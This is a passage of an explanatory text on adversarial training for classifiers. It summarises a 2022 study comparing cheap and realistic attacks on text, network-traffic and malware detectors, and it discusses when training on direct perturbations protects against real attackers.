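Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in three fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained classifiers on attacks that take little compute and don't account for the field's rules, then tested the classifiers against attacks designed to follow those rules.

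| Field | What the realistic attack does | Did cheap training protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | replaces words with synonyms | to a limited extent |
| Traffic from networks of hijacked computers | changes traffic features within realistic limits | yes |
| Windows malware | edits program files | hardly at all |

A defender would want training on direct perturbations to work because they are much faster to generate. A realistic malware attack took 45 seconds per sample, compared with 0.002 seconds for a direct perturbation. At those speeds, 10,000 samples take more than five days with the realistic attack and about 20 seconds with direct perturbations. But generating more direct perturbations did not make up for how they differ from realistic attacks.

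To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes. They measured size relative to the nearest real example of the class that the attacker wanted to imitate:

aggressiveness = (distance from the original to the altered sample) / (distance from the original to that nearest example)

An attack that moves a malicious sample by 2 units, when the nearest harmless sample is 4 units away, has an aggressiveness of 0.5. For network traffic, the quick, unrealistic attacks moved samples in similar directions and by similar amounts to the realistic ones. For malware, the unrealistic attack moved samples in different directions and much less far than the realistic one, so the detector's retraining included few examples that resembled the realistic attack.

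The favourable result for network traffic calls for some caution. The realistic attack in that experiment still edits features directly, though within limits, and doesn't produce actual traffic. It is closer to the direct perturbations used in training than the malware experiment's edited programs are, which makes it easier for the defence to succeed.

### When training on direct attacks carries over

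Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of a sample x that the training is meant to cover, and C(x) the set of versions that attackers can get to the classifier. If S(x) contains C(x) and the classifier is right about everything in S(x), no available attack can work. This holds whether or not the training samples were realistic, and whether the attacker made the changes with software, with a printer or by hand.

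This protection can fail if attackers go outside S(x), as they did with the patches covering a quarter of a face image after training on smaller rectangles. It can also fail inside S(x), because training uses only some of the possible attacks and may not teach the classifier to handle the rest. SL2013's feature training could in principle change any feature, but EvadeML still evaded the detector with 38% of the files.

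A larger S(x) is therefore not always safer. If it includes harmless files with a malicious label, or images that have turned grey, the classifier can't classify everything in it correctly. The best choice covers what attackers can do and little else, but the match doesn't have to be exact. Training on rectangles protected the face classifier against glasses frames much better than the standard defences did, even though the frames aren't rectangles.

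When somebody performs an attack, C(x) contains the copies, including those that look unsuccessful but happen to pass. A direct attacker could submit any of these copies as data, so copying error can't defeat a defence that works against every direct input. It can still defeat a defence that covers only a small neighbourhood around each ordinary sample, because a person's copy may fall well outside that neighbourhood.

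Qin and colleagues' adversarial training had no such size limit. Its failure, like those of the Go defences, more likely happened inside S(x).

Defending a behavioural login would require training samples that reflect actions people can perform, just as the rectangles reflect areas stickers can cover. The closest equivalent to a conserved feature would be something an impostor can't change, perhaps the force of a step.
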